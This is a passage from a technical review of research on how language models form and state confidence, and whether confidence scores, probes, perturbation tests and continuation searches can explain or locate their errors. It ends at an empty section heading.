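Kumaran and colleagues tested whether a model computes its confidence when asked for it, or earlier, as it processes the answer. They showed Gemma 3 27B a trivia question and the short answer it had already given. A line break followed the answer, then instructions to choose one of ten ratings from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ended with a colon, after which the model gave its rating.

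A language model's activations at any position can depend only on the text up to that position. At the line break after the answer, they can reflect the question and the answer but not the later request for a rating. If changing the activations there shifts the rating in a predictable direction, the model had already begun to form its confidence by that point. Kumaran and colleagues tested this with five kinds of intervention, using the token just after the line break as a control.

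Steering adds the average difference between high-confidence and low-confidence cases to the activations. Adding it at the line break raised the rating and subtracting it lowered the rating, with the largest effect in layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62. Steering at the final colon also changed the rating, but mainly in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the control token had no effect.

Patching damages a computation and then restores one piece of it. The researchers replaced the answer's internal representation with an average taken from other answers, and confidence dropped to the lowest rating. Restoring the original activations at the line break in only layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence. If the damage had lowered confidence from 0.85 to 0.05, this would raise it to about 0.24. Restoring the activations at the control token recovered no confidence.

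Noising replaces the activations at one position with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence cases, which removes the information about the current case. Noising the line break or the final colon partly disrupted the ratings, but noising the control token did not.

Swapping replaces the activations from one question with those from another. Confidence fell when a high-confidence case received line-break activations from a low-confidence one, and rose when the swap was reversed. Any swap might disturb the model, so swaps between cases with similar confidence served as a comparison. Since the two questions were about different things, the line break must carry information about confidence and not just the content of the answer.

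Attention blocking prevents one position from using information at another. The test mainly used a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking the colon's access to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than the control did. Blocking its access to the line break changed about 21%. Blocking the line break's access to the answer changed about 20%, and this effect occurred in earlier layers.

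These results support the idea that the model forms its confidence just after the answer and retrieves it when asked. The partial effects suggest that there are other routes too. Blocking the direct path from the line break to the colon had no detectable effect with the original prompt, probably because information could travel through the hundred or more instruction tokens in between. Kumaran and colleagues describe retrieval as the dominant route, but not the only one, in the settings they studied.

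### Richer than token probability, but not more accurate

The same study tested whether stated confidence just repeats the token probabilities of the answer. Six summaries of those probabilities, including the average and minimum, together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence. The activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Interventions at the token just before the answer, where the model computes the first word of its reply, had no effect on stated confidence. Stated confidence therefore seems to involve evaluating the finished answer.

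A richer evaluation is not necessarily more accurate. Gemma's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71, slightly below the 0.75 of the average token probability. The 38% is variance in the model's stated confidence, and some of it may be unrelated to whether the answer is right. If a model added 0.1 to its confidence in every answer about sport, its activations would explain that variation and token probabilities might not, but the addition would not help find errors.

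### Information that the stated score leaves out

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* finds that the directions for accuracy and stated confidence are nearly at right angles, but this doesn't by itself prove that accuracy and stated confidence are unrelated. Suppose two internal values are always equal, and one probe uses only the first while another uses only the second. The probes would make identical predictions even though their directions are at right angles.

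An intervention in the same paper gives better evidence that the stated score leaves out information in the model's activations that could improve its calibration. The researchers used a probe to predict the model's success rate on each question from its activations, then steered the model to state approximately that figure. On mathematics problems, ECE fell from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral 7B, from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5 7B.

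A developer could get much the same benefit by displaying the probe's prediction directly. The prediction also does little to explain why an answer failed, because the probe uses activations from before the model starts answering and so can't detect which mistake the model later makes.

The paper also claims that reasoning interferes with stated confidence. When the prompt asked only for a confidence rating, the cosine similarity between a direction for confidence and one for accuracy reached 0.26 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 opposite directions). When the prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. The paper calls this a "reasoning contamination effect", but the combined prompt asked for the rating first, and the researchers recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The instruction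 to solve the problem may therefore have caused the change.

### Confidence in its own answer

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the model components that raise stated confidence in wrong answers. They had two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, answer factual questions and then rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 99. They measured each model's preference for high ratings by subtracting the average logit of six low numbers, such as 10 and 20, from the average logit of six high numbers, such as 80 and 90.

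They then replaced each wrong answer with the correct one. Where this made the model much less confident, the researchers traced the internal connections responsible for the difference. Fewer than 0.6% of all connections were enough to reproduce most of the effect. Removing those connections eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high confidence on the two question sets where the researchers tested this. Within each model, the most important components were largely the same across question sets.

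A follow-up test on Qwen2.5-3B compared four replacements for the model's wrong answer. The examples are for a question about Henry Feilden's occupation, which the model had answered "architect".

| Replacement | Example | Average change in preference for high confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | politician | −8.50 |
| Correct answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
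| Unrelated answer of similar length | board game | −8.68 |

Confidence fell by about the same amount whether the new answer was right, wrong or absurd. Zhao and colleagues conclude that these components respond to the answer the model has committed to, largely regardless of whether it is correct.

This doesn't rule out a real evaluation of the answer. If a model has mistakenly learned that Feilden was an architect, carefully comparing the answer with what it has learned would lead it to reject "politician" too. But such a comparison should probably reject "board game" more firmly than "priest", and the drops differed by only about one point. A simpler signal, such as whether the answer matches the one the model would have given, would fit the results better.

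The finding applies to one kind of confident error. Zhao and colleagues searched for the components only among wrong answers where substituting the correct answer sharply lowered confidence. In another group, where the correct answer raised confidence, the ten most important components were entirely different. The replacement test also covered only one model and one question set.

Suppressing the components greatly improved calibration. On one question set, the best setting reduced ECE from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.018 for Llama. Platt scaling, which needs no access to the model's internals, gave a lower ECE than suppression in all four of the paper's comparisons. The circuit is therefore more useful for understanding how a model produces inflated scores than for correcting them.

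### Which errors can the model fix?

An internal evaluation would be more useful for explaining failures if it also indicated how to correct them. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean et al., 2026) tested this by showing Gemma 3 27B its own answers to 7,227 trivia questions. The model first judged whether each answer was correct, then gave a second answer. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%.

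Gemma endorsed 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. Of 100 wrong answers, it would flag about 32 and change 31 of those. It would also change about 18 of the 68 it had endorsed. Roughly a third of the changes produced a right answer, so it would correct about 15 of the 100 errors.

The researchers interpret this using a distinction from neuroscience. A first-order score comes from the same signal that selected the answer. A second-order score comes from a separate evaluation, much as a person who can't recall a name may still recognise that a suggested one is wrong. They argue that a first-order system cannot conclude that it has made an error, because the answer it chose always has the highest probability. That goes too far, because the most probable answer may have a probability of only 0.3, which makes it more likely to be wrong than right.

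Their measurements are more persuasive. Token probability was no better than chance at separating the wrong answers Gemma flagged from the ones it endorsed, with an AUROC of 0.481. Stated confidence reached 0.737, and a probe on the activations at the line break reached 0.89 to 0.96, depending on the analysis. Plausibility also affected the evaluation. When the researchers supplied the wrong answers, Gemma was better at rejecting unrelated answers than plausible ones, unlike the small Qwen model in the replacement test.

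Patching showed that activations at the line break can produce error detection in Gemma. Replacing the answer's representation with an average almost eliminated the model's ability to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, and restoring the line-break activations in one layer recovered about 74% of that ability. But removing the information at the line break alone had no effect, because the answer's last token also carried much of it.

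The most relevant result for diagnosis comes from the 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed. A score that predicted which changes would succeed would identify errors that asking again could fix. Stated confidence was close to chance at separating successful corrections from failed ones, with an AUROC of 0.524. The probe reached 0.614, which is some evidence that it contains information about whether a correction will succeed, but the signal is too weak for a developer to rely on.

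The probe scored higher in other tests, reaching 0.774 on the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.813 to 0.858 when the researchers supplied Gemma with wrong answers. Gemma could often have answered the questions in that second test correctly from the start, so the probe may mainly have identified questions the model could already answer. The directions that predicted successful corrections also differed between trivia and a test of logical relations between sentences, so a developer would probably need to train a new probe for each task.

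### Short answers and long reasoning

Evidence that Gemma evaluates its answers may be compatible with the experiments in which vision-language models stayed confident after researchers hid all their reasoning, because the models, tasks and answer lengths differ. Gemma has 27 billion parameters and answered trivia questions in a few tokens, mostly without written reasoning. The vision-language models had 4 or 8 billion parameters and wrote image descriptions and long arguments about visual questions.

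A model may be able to judge whether "Paris" fits a question about the capital of France but not be able to check each line of a geometry proof. It might judge only whether the proof's last line looks plausible.

Kumaran and colleagues tested one reasoning model, the 24-billion-parameter Magistral Small, which wrote out its reasoning before answering trivia questions. Patching and swapping at the line break still changed its confidence, but noising there had no more effect than the control. Activations at the end of the reasoning predicted stated confidence about as well as those at the line break, so the stated confidence probably had more than one source. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) similarly describes stated confidence as consistent with a readout of uncertainty spread across the reasoning.

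Neither result shows that confidence depends on whether the reasoning is valid, because the activations could reflect only the length of the reasoning or the difficulty of the question. Magistral also gave the top rating to about 92% of its answers, which left little variation to explain. Kumaran and colleagues did not test Magistral with individual faulty steps, so it could be evaluating the answer well and the argument poorly.

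### Which inputs made the model uncertain?

When a model predicts a probability or a number from a fixed set of inputs, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, researchers can estimate how much each input contributed to the uncertainty. This differs from explaining the prediction itself. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which an outcome $Y$ has mean $X$ and standard deviation $Z$. An explanation of the predicted mean attributes it entirely to $X$, although $Z$ determines how far the outcome is likely to be from that mean.

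Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who cooperate. To explain a prediction, researchers treat the input features as players and average the effect of adding each feature over every possible order. Watson and colleagues use entropy as the payoff, so the result is each feature's contribution to uncertainty. With two features, the contribution of the first is

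$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[H(Y \mid x_1) - H(Y)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[H(Y \mid x_1, x_2) - H(Y \mid x_2)\bigr]$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the prediction when the model has only the features listed. Suppose a classifier judges whether a cone is to the left of a car, and the two features are the brightness of the photograph and the size of the cone. In this case, the photograph is dark and the cone is large:

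| Features available | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 |
| Brightness (dark) | 0.9 |
| Size (large) | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.8 |

Darkness adds 0.4 bits of uncertainty if it is added first and 0.5 if it is added second, so its average contribution is 0.45. Large size removes 0.2 bits if it is added first and 0.1 if it is added second, so its average contribution is −0.15. The two contributions add up to 0.30, the difference between having both features and having neither. By this account, the model is uncertain mainly because the photograph is dark.

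The exact calculation quickly becomes impractical because the number of feature combinations doubles with each new feature, so Watson and colleagues use approximations. They also distinguish uncertainty due to the data from uncertainty due to the model by measuring how much several versions of the model disagree.

Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, work directly with that disagreement. If $M$ models make predictions $y_1, \dots, y_M$ with average $\bar{y}$, the uncertainty is the variance

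$$s^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(y_m - \bar{y})^2$$

Their method first divides each model's prediction among the input features, using any standard explanation technique. If $e_{im}$ is the part of model $m$'s prediction that comes from feature $i$, and $\bar{e}_i$ is the average of that part over the models, each pair of features contributes

$$R_{ij} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(e_{im} - \bar{e}_i)(e_{jm} - \bar{e}_j)$$

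This covariance is positive when models that assign a large effect to one feature also assign a large effect to the other. If the parts of each prediction sum to the whole prediction, all the values of $R_{ij}$ sum to $s^2$.

Suppose two models predict how many days patients will stay in hospital, based on age and blood pressure:

| | Model A: age + blood pressure | Model B: age + blood pressure | Variance |
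|---|---|---|---|
| First patient | 2 + 2 = 4 days | 4 + 4 = 8 days | 4 |
| Second patient | 2 + 4 = 6 days | 4 + 2 = 6 days | 0 |

For the first patient, age alone contributes 1 to the variance, blood pressure alone contributes 1, and their joint contribution adds another 2. For the second patient, the separate contributions are the same, but the joint contribution is −2, so the total is zero. The models all predict six days for this patient, but for different reasons. A chart that showed only the separate contributions would suggest uncertainty where the variance is zero.

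As with agreement between repeated samples, a variance of zero doesn't mean the prediction is right, because both models may have learned the same mistake.

Reconstruction gives a more visual explanation. Watson and colleagues describe CLUE, a method that changes an input as little as possible while making the model less uncertain. For example, such a method might reconstruct a chest X-ray without a pacemaker's shadow. If the classifier then became confident, the shadow would be a plausible reason for its uncertainty.

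However, Bley and colleagues warn that biases in the generating model can affect explanations of this kind. A generator trained on few images of tumours might remove a small one along with the shadow, and the classifier might then become confident that the patient was healthy. A radiologist would have to check every difference between the two images.

### An explanation of the score or of the error?

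All of these methods explain why a model is uncertain, not why it is wrong. Watson and colleagues contrast their method, which divides up the entropy, with LossSHAP, which explains the error by using Shapley values to divide up the loss, $-\log_2 p_y$. Here $p_y$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer.

Entropy is the average loss the model would have if its own probabilities were correct. The actual loss depends on the correct answer, so LossSHAP needs labelled data.

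Entropy and loss differ most when a model is confidently wrong. Suppose a model gives "left" a probability of 0.90 and "right" a probability of 0.10, but the cone is on the right. The entropy is 0.47 bits and the loss is 3.32 bits. An explanation of uncertainty divides the 0.47 bits among the inputs and leaves most of the loss unexplained. As the model becomes more certain of the wrong answer, the entropy falls and the loss rises.

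Even when the score is low, its cause may not be the cause of the error. Suppose a developer can change one factor at a time in a wrong answer about the cone and the car:

| Change | Score | Answer | What the factor explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpen a blurred photograph | 0.55 → 0.92 | wrong → right | The score and the error |
| Sharpen a blurred photograph, but the model also reverses the relation | 0.55 → 0.92 | wrong → wrong | Only the score |
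| Correct a reversed relation in a sharp photograph | 0.92 → 0.92 | wrong → right | Only the error |

In the first two rows, a method that attributes uncertainty to inputs could correctly identify blur as the reason for the low score. In the second row, acting on that explanation would make the model more confident in the same mistake, so someone who looked only at the score would think the problem had been solved.

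Earlier experiments show that what explains a model's scores may not explain its errors, and vice versa. In Kim and Kang's experiment, the text before an answer explained the low token-probability scores but not the errors, which stayed the same when the text changed. In Ferdous's food photographs, darkness explained most of Qwen2-VL's errors but hardly affected its scores.

The steering experiments on stated confidence also identified causes of the score but not of the error. The probe that predicted successful corrections is a partial exception, because it provided a little information about which wrong answers the model could correct.

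When a model is confidently wrong, its training data could be the source of both the error and the high score. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* looks for training examples that influenced a model's stated confidence. Suppose a model is 95% confident in the false claim that Feilden was an architect. If the most influential examples repeat that claim, they may explain both the answer and the confidence. If they are unrelated texts in which people say they are 95% sure of something, they may explain only how the model learned to sound certain. Confirming the first explanation would require retraining the model without those examples and checking whether both its answer and its confidence changed.

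## Can richer signals name the type of failure or find the failing step?

Some researchers look for more evidence about a failure than a confidence score provides. They rerun the question with a damaged or missing image, have the model continue its reasoning from different points, or reword the question. Some of these tests can show what would correct an error, but researchers usually need to know the right answer to use them. Signals that don't require the right answer have so far been much less reliable.

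### Rerunning the question

HalluPrism, the method that Prakash and colleagues propose, asks a vision-language model the same question six or seven more times with a changed image or prompt. It then computes three scores from 0 to 1:

- Visual sensitivity ($V$) is high when the answer or its confidence changes after software blurs, crops, darkens or adds noise to the image.
- Confidence retention ($L$) is the model's confidence with a blank canvas divided by its confidence with the real image, up to a maximum of 1.
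- Instability ($A$) is high when the answer changes after the model has to describe the image first. For captions about spatial relations, it also rises if the model gives the same answer to the opposite relation.

The formula for the first score is

$$V = 0.6\,F + 0.4\,\min(2D,\ 1)$$

where $F$ is the share of the four damaged images that change the answer and $D$ is the average change in confidence.

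Suppose the model says "yes", with a confidence of 0.90, when asked whether the cone is to the left of the car. It switches to "no" on the blurred photograph, with a confidence of 0.60, but still says "yes" on the cropped, dark and noisy versions, with confidences of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.90. One answer in four has changed and the average shift in confidence is 0.15, so $V$ is 0.15 + 0.12, or 0.27. On a blank canvas the model still says "yes", with a confidence of 0.81, so $L$ is 0.90. Describing the photograph first lowers the model's confidence by 0.10, and the model also says "yes" when the question changes from left to right. The method weights the first result by 0.4 and the second by 0.6, so $A$ is 0.04 + 0.60, or 0.64.

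$L$ is the highest score here, but that means little because $L$ was the highest in 58,287 of the 58,440 answers in the experiments. This is partly because $L$ doesn't take into account what the model answers. A model that answers "yes" with a confidence of 0.9 for the photograph and "no" with 0.9 for the blank canvas gets an $L$ of 1, although it evidently used the photograph. When Prakash and colleagues also required the answer to stay the same, $L$ was the highest in only 51.6% of cases. They therefore use the three scores together.

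### How much the dataset gives away

Four models each answered the same 14,610 questions from four datasets, giving 58,440 answers. HallusionBench contains illusions and other misleading images, VizWiz contains photographs and questions from blind and low-vision people, POPE contains questions about which objects appear in a picture, and VSR contains captions about spatial relations. For each dataset and for all four combined, a classifier predicted a label from the confidence score, the three HalluPrism scores, or both.

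| Dataset | What the classifier separates | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, three scores | AUROC, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HallusionBench | attribute questions from object questions | 0.634 | 0.769 | 0.801 |
| VizWiz | unanswerable questions from answerable ones | 0.707 | 0.817 | 0.825 |
| POPE | wrong answers from right ones | 0.823 | 0.839 | 0.860 |
| VSR | wrong answers from right ones | 0.722 | 0.724 | 0.735 |
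| All four together | five labels | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

The method looks much better in the last row than in the others because the label largely follows from the dataset. Every VSR caption is labeled "spatial" and every POPE question is labeled "object hallucination", whether or not the model answered correctly. A classifier given only the dataset's name reached an AUROC of 0.976, slightly above the 0.95 reached with the three scores.

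The three scores probably help a classifier recognise the dataset. For example, only VSR has the test with the opposite relation, and the open-ended answers in VizWiz can change in more ways than a "yes" or "no" can. When a classifier already had the dataset, the model and the confidence score, adding the HalluPrism scores raised AUROC only from 0.986 to 0.991.

Macro-F1 rose more, by 0.078 to 0.783. For each label, this measure combines the share of the classifier's predictions that are correct with the share of real cases it finds. It then averages the results so that rare labels count as much as common ones. The scores therefore appear to help with the rarer labels. In a stricter version that labeled all right answers "no failure", macro-F1 rose by 0.040, to only 0.348.

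HallusionBench is the only one of the four datasets with more than one type of failure. All POPE errors count as object errors and all VSR errors as spatial errors, so on these two datasets the classifier was only detecting errors. The VSR result is the least encouraging because only spatial captions had the additional test, yet the gain over confidence was 0.002.

Even the HallusionBench result is not really a diagnosis, because reading a question is enough to tell whether it is about an attribute or an object. A better test would use only the wrong answers, about 1,500 of the 3,804, and label each by what the model did wrong.

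On VizWiz, the scores may partly be detecting that the model has already said it can't answer, so the answer itself may contain much of the same information. The models were told to reply "unanswerable" when a photograph was too unclear, and they got 77.4% of the unanswerable questions right. The answer stayed the same when a blank canvas replaced the photograph for 78% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 22% of the answerable ones.

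Prakash and colleagues also trained error detectors on three datasets and tested them on the fourth. The AUROCs ranged from 0.20 to 0.49, all worse than chance, but the labels may have been reversed in the calculation. The detector that used confidence got 0.20 on POPE, where confidence usually reaches about 0.8, and on the other datasets its AUROC was also about one minus its usual value. If so, correcting the labels would still leave the HalluPrism scores worse than confidence on all four datasets.

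### Whether the scores match their names

If $V$ measured only problems with the image, ruining the image should change $V$ more than it changes the other two scores. Prakash and colleagues ran 48 such checks, applying three kinds of damage to each of 16 model-dataset pairs. They severely damaged the image, replaced the question with an unrelated one such as "What is the capital city of France?", or reversed the relation or the expected answer. A check passed if the intended score changed the most.

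Only 18 of the 48 checks passed, and about 16 would pass if each score were equally likely to change the most. The passes were 11 of 16 image checks, 5 of 16 relation checks and 2 of 16 language checks. In all five relation checks that passed, the intended score changed by at most 0.003. Oddly, ruining the image lowered $V$ in all 16 image checks, perhaps because further blur makes little difference to an image that is already ruined.

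Prakash and colleagues accept that the scores are entangled and treat them as one joint pattern. That is a reasonable way to build a classifier, but it means a developer can't conclude from a high $V$ that the image was the problem, or from a high $L$ that the model guessed from the question.

Human judgement offers little support for such readings either. The three annotators all chose the same label for only 20.5% of the 200 examples. After they settled their disagreements, 107 examples had a clear source, and 71 of these were mismatches between image and text. Prakash and colleagues compared these labels with the score that was highest relative to its average for the model and dataset. The two agreed in about 36% of the 107 cases, while choosing "mismatch" every time would have agreed with the labels in 66%.

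The three formulas that combined these scores with confidence also made abstention worse. Even the best one lowered AUROC from 0.783 to 0.767 overall, and from 0.81 to 0.73 for Qwen3-VL. One formula multiplied confidence by $1 - \max(V, L, A)$. Since $L$ is usually close to 1, most scores end up near zero, and small differences in $L$ decide the ranking. Among the 5% of answers ranked highest by this formula, 29% were wrong, compared with 1.8% when answers were ranked by confidence alone.

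### Choosing a repair from the scores

An imperfect diagnosis can still help to choose a repair. Prakash and colleagues used the relatively highest score to pick one of three corrections: sharpen and enlarge the image, tell the model not to rely on what is usually true, or make it describe the objects and their relation first. They compared this method with the step-by-step prompt that had turned many of Qwen3-VL's right answers on VSR into wrong ones.

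| Correction | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 87.4% |
| Step-by-step prompt for every caption | 8 of 43 (18.6%) | 46 of 297 (15.5%) | 76.2% |
| Correction chosen from the scores | 9 of 43 (20.9%) | 8 of 297 (2.7%) | 87.6% |

The fix-and-break identity gives 0.874 + 0.026 − 0.024 = 0.876 for the chosen corrections. They fixed nine of the 340 captions and broke eight, a net gain of one. Almost all of their advantage over the step-by-step prompt came from breaking fewer captions.

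This was also the most favourable case. Over all models and datasets, accuracy was 76.6% with no correction, 75.7% with the step-by-step prompt and 75.9% with the chosen corrections. To raise accuracy from that baseline, corrections must fix wrong answers at more than 3.3 times the rate at which they break right ones. The chosen corrections fixed 10.0% of wrong answers and broke 3.9% of right ones, a ratio of about 2.6.

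It is also unclear whether the diagnosis caused the lower break rate. Sharpening an image may break fewer answers than telling a model to reason at length, regardless of which answers receive it. Assigning the same three corrections at random would help test this. If random assignment fixed as many answers and broke as few, using the scores to choose corrections would have made no difference.

### Three ways for reasoning to fail

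When a long chain of reasoning fails, a developer may want to know whether to try again, return to an earlier step or use a stronger model. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) defines three types of failure that roughly correspond to these choices. The researchers ran the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of the reasoning model Qwen3 on 35,854 hard mathematics problems, with each model usually making four attempts per problem.

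They divided each wrong attempt into steps of at least 400 tokens. At the start and after roughly every second step, they had the model continue from that point at least eight times and counted how often it reached the right answer. If $\hat{p}_t$ is the success rate after step $t$, the best rate still reachable is

$$V_t^* = \max_{t' \geq t} \hat{p}_{t'}$$

The maximum allows for reasoning that goes astray and then recovers. An attempt counts as unrecoverable from the first step at which $V_t^*$ is 0.1 or lower. This gives three types:

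- In a capability gap, the attempt is unrecoverable from the start, before the model has written anything.
- In a near miss, the attempt remains recoverable to the end, although its final answer is wrong.
- In a derailed attempt, which the paper calls a PIT, the model starts with a reasonable chance and loses it partway through. The step where this happens is the point of no recovery.

Here is a made-up attempt at a geometry problem, with eight continuations from each tested point:

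| After step | Successful continuations | Success rate | Best rate still reachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model chooses a sound method, takes an awkward detour in step 2 and recovers by step 4. It then drops a minus sign and does not correct it. The attempt counts as derailed, and the recorded point of no recovery is step 6. The sign error could also be in step 5, which the researchers would not have tested. If two of the eight continuations from step 8 had succeeded, the attempt would have counted as a near miss. If every row had shown zero, it would have counted as a capability gap.

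This is closer to an explanation than a confidence score is, because it identifies a change that could have prevented the failure. Returning to step 4 would give the model about a 38% chance of success, while continuing from step 6 would give it almost none. But the test doesn't show what went wrong in between. The point of no recovery also may not be the first invalid step, since a model can make an early mistake and correct it later.

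The labels are also uncertain because they depend on few continuations. If the true chance of success at some point were 20%, eight independent continuations would all fail about 17% of the time. Subhnil and colleagues had a second set of labels for the smaller model, based on half as many continuations. Of the 815 attempts that appeared in both sets and were labeled derailed in the second, 84 had a different type in the main set.

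### What the probes could tell apart

Subhnil and colleagues trained a confidence probe to predict from hidden states whether the final answer would be right. The probe was well calibrated and reached an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier given only eleven features of the written text, such as the number of sentences and the frequency of backtracking, reached 0.77 for the 8-billion-parameter model, so the hidden states added only a little.

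A wrong attempt counted as missed if its final score was 0.5 or higher. For the larger model, the probe missed 81% of the derailed attempts, 80% of the capability gaps and 47% of the near misses. The probe was well calibrated and about 83% of all attempts were right, so even a doubtful attempt could easily score above 0.5. With a stricter threshold, such as 0.9, the probe would miss fewer failures.

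The probe missed derailed attempts more often than near misses. A randomly chosen derailed attempt scored higher than a randomly chosen near miss 76% of the time. After the researchers adjusted for length, difficulty, the position of the answer and the success rate at the start, a gap of 12.5 percentage points in miss rates remained. For the smaller model the gap was 3.7 points, below the 8-point minimum they had set in advance for an effect worth counting.

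A low score therefore gives some information about the failure type. About 21% of the larger model's wrong attempts that scored below 0.5 were near misses, compared with 9% of all its wrong attempts. Capability gaps were still the most common type in both groups, so the best single guess at the failure type would be the same with or without the score.

A second probe read the same hidden states, but its training labels for wrong attempts were based on the success rates of continuations. It reversed the order, scoring derailed attempts above near misses only 40% of the time. This is unsurprising, because a near miss by definition has a success rate above 0.1 at its last tested point and a derailed attempt doesn't. The probes also differed in other ways, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the labels. But the order changed with the probe, so a developer shouldn't treat it as a fact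 about the language model.

The clearest positive result came from a classifier that separated problems with capability gaps from problems with derailed attempts. For each problem, it used transcoder features from one completed wrong attempt. Transcoders approximate part of a layer's computation with a very large set of features, only a few of which are active at once.

| Model size | Transcoder classifier | Same method on hidden states | Best baseline without internal data | Gain over baseline |
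|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.667 | 0.580 | 0.618 | 0.049 |
| 8 billion | 0.721 | 0.646 | 0.666 | 0.055 |

The figures are AUROCs. The researchers had required a gain of at least 0.05, which the classifier achieved for the larger model and narrowly missed for the smaller one. After they removed problems with doubtful labels, the gains rose to 0.083 and 0.065. The result suggests that a model's internal features contain some information about whether a problem is too hard for it.

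A developer could use such a classifier to decide whether to return to an earlier step or send the problem to a stronger model. But an AUROC of 0.72 would lead to many wrong choices, and the baseline achieved most of that score using sources such as the question, the written reasoning and the token probabilities. The classifier also only applies to answers already known to be wrong. Its labels were assigned to problems rather than individual attempts, and for the smaller model, the attempt used as input was often not the one that determined the label.

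### Finding the step where recovery ends

Finding the point of no recovery turned out to be harder than distinguishing these two types of problem. Subhnil and colleagues compared their probes with a rule that uses only the number of steps, $n$, and predicts

$$t = \text{round}\bigl(f \times (n-1)\bigr)$$

The fraction $f$ comes from other derailed attempts. If $f$ is 0.75 and an attempt has 21 steps, the rule predicts step 15. A prediction counts as correct if it is within two steps of the recorded point, so this one is correct if the recorded point is anywhere from step 13 to step 17. The rule works fairly well because the point of no recovery tends to come late, at a median of 70% of the way through an attempt for the smaller model and 75% for the larger one.

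The most direct alternative to the length rule was a probe trained to predict the failing step from a completed attempt. On 2,289 derailed attempts by the smaller model, the probe was correct for 46.3% and the rule for 46.9%, and the probe did not beat the rule in any of ten training runs. For the larger model, the researchers tested only a probe that estimated success rates, which was correct for 43%, compared with 50% for the rule.

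Some evidence suggests that the probes learned more than length. On about a third of the derailed attempts, either the probe or the rule was correct, but not both. Under one training scheme, averaging five probes also beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 5.0), although the gain under another scheme could have been due to chance.

Two problems with the data may have hurt the probes' performance. The software often read the hidden states at an earlier position than intended, and for about half of the attempts, the reading for the last step came from an earlier step. The recorded points of no recovery are also noisy, which limits how well any method can match them. The result is therefore good evidence that these probes don't work, but only weak evidence that hidden states lack the information.

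Searching with continuations did much better. One search tested every second step and then narrowed the range, coming within two steps of the recorded point in 80% of cases after reading an average of 6.6 points per attempt. The comparison favors this search because it used the same continuations that had defined the recorded points. The search would also take a lot of computation in practice, since even four continuations from each point would mean generating about 26 more pieces of reasoning per attempt. Somebody would also need the right answer to tell which continuations had succeeded.

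### Errors that another wording can correct

For short factual questions, there may be no reasoning step to return to, but a developer can still reword the question and ask again. Kim and colleagues used rewording to separate semantic illusions, which at least one rewording corrects, from confabulations and expressed uncertainty, which no rewording corrects.

The full test used 30 paraphrases of each question, several instructions and five sampling settings. Ten paraphrases gave nearly the same labels as 30, with a kappa of about 0.8. The researchers also checked whether the paraphrases gave the answer away. On average, the paraphrases didn't make the correct answer more probable for either semantic illusions or confabulations.

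If a differently worded prompt produces the right answer, the model may not need a search tool or further training. Kim and colleagues reviewed 91 papers on hallucination. About 15% concluded that models needed outside knowledge, but roughly three-quarters of those had never tested whether another wording, instruction or sampling setting would correct the error.

However, one success among many attempts is weak evidence that the model knows the answer. Across the paraphrases of a typical semantic illusion, Gemma 3 12B was right only 17% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B only 13%. A success may also be luck, since a model with a 2% chance of guessing correctly would get at least one right answer in 30 independent attempts 45% of the time. More attempts can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, so Kim and colleagues describe the number of confabulations as an upper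 limit on the knowledge a model can't reach.

The labels also depend heavily on the instructions. Without an invitation to express doubt, 36% of the errors were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. When the researchers added an instruction allowing the model to say "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. The share of semantic illusions hardly changed. A developer comparing the number of confabulations from two models should therefore give both the same instructions.

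Outside knowledge was the only kind of remedy that corrected a substantial share of confabulations, and it corrected only about 20%. The methods may often have supplied facts other than the missing ones. Kim and colleagues also found that these methods flagged all three types of error at similar rates, so they used outside knowledge on errors that rewording might have corrected.

Semantic illusions overlap with near misses and derailed attempts because starting again can correct all three. Confabulations resemble capability gaps because no tested attempt succeeds in either case. In both studies, however, the researchers needed the right answer to assign the type. Developers can use these tests to study past failures, but on a new question they would have to predict the type from something else. Subhnil and colleagues cite Islah, Abbes and colleagues (2026), who attempt this by using the token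 probabilities of failed attempts to predict which intervention will lead to a correct answer.

### Ambiguous question or missing knowledge?

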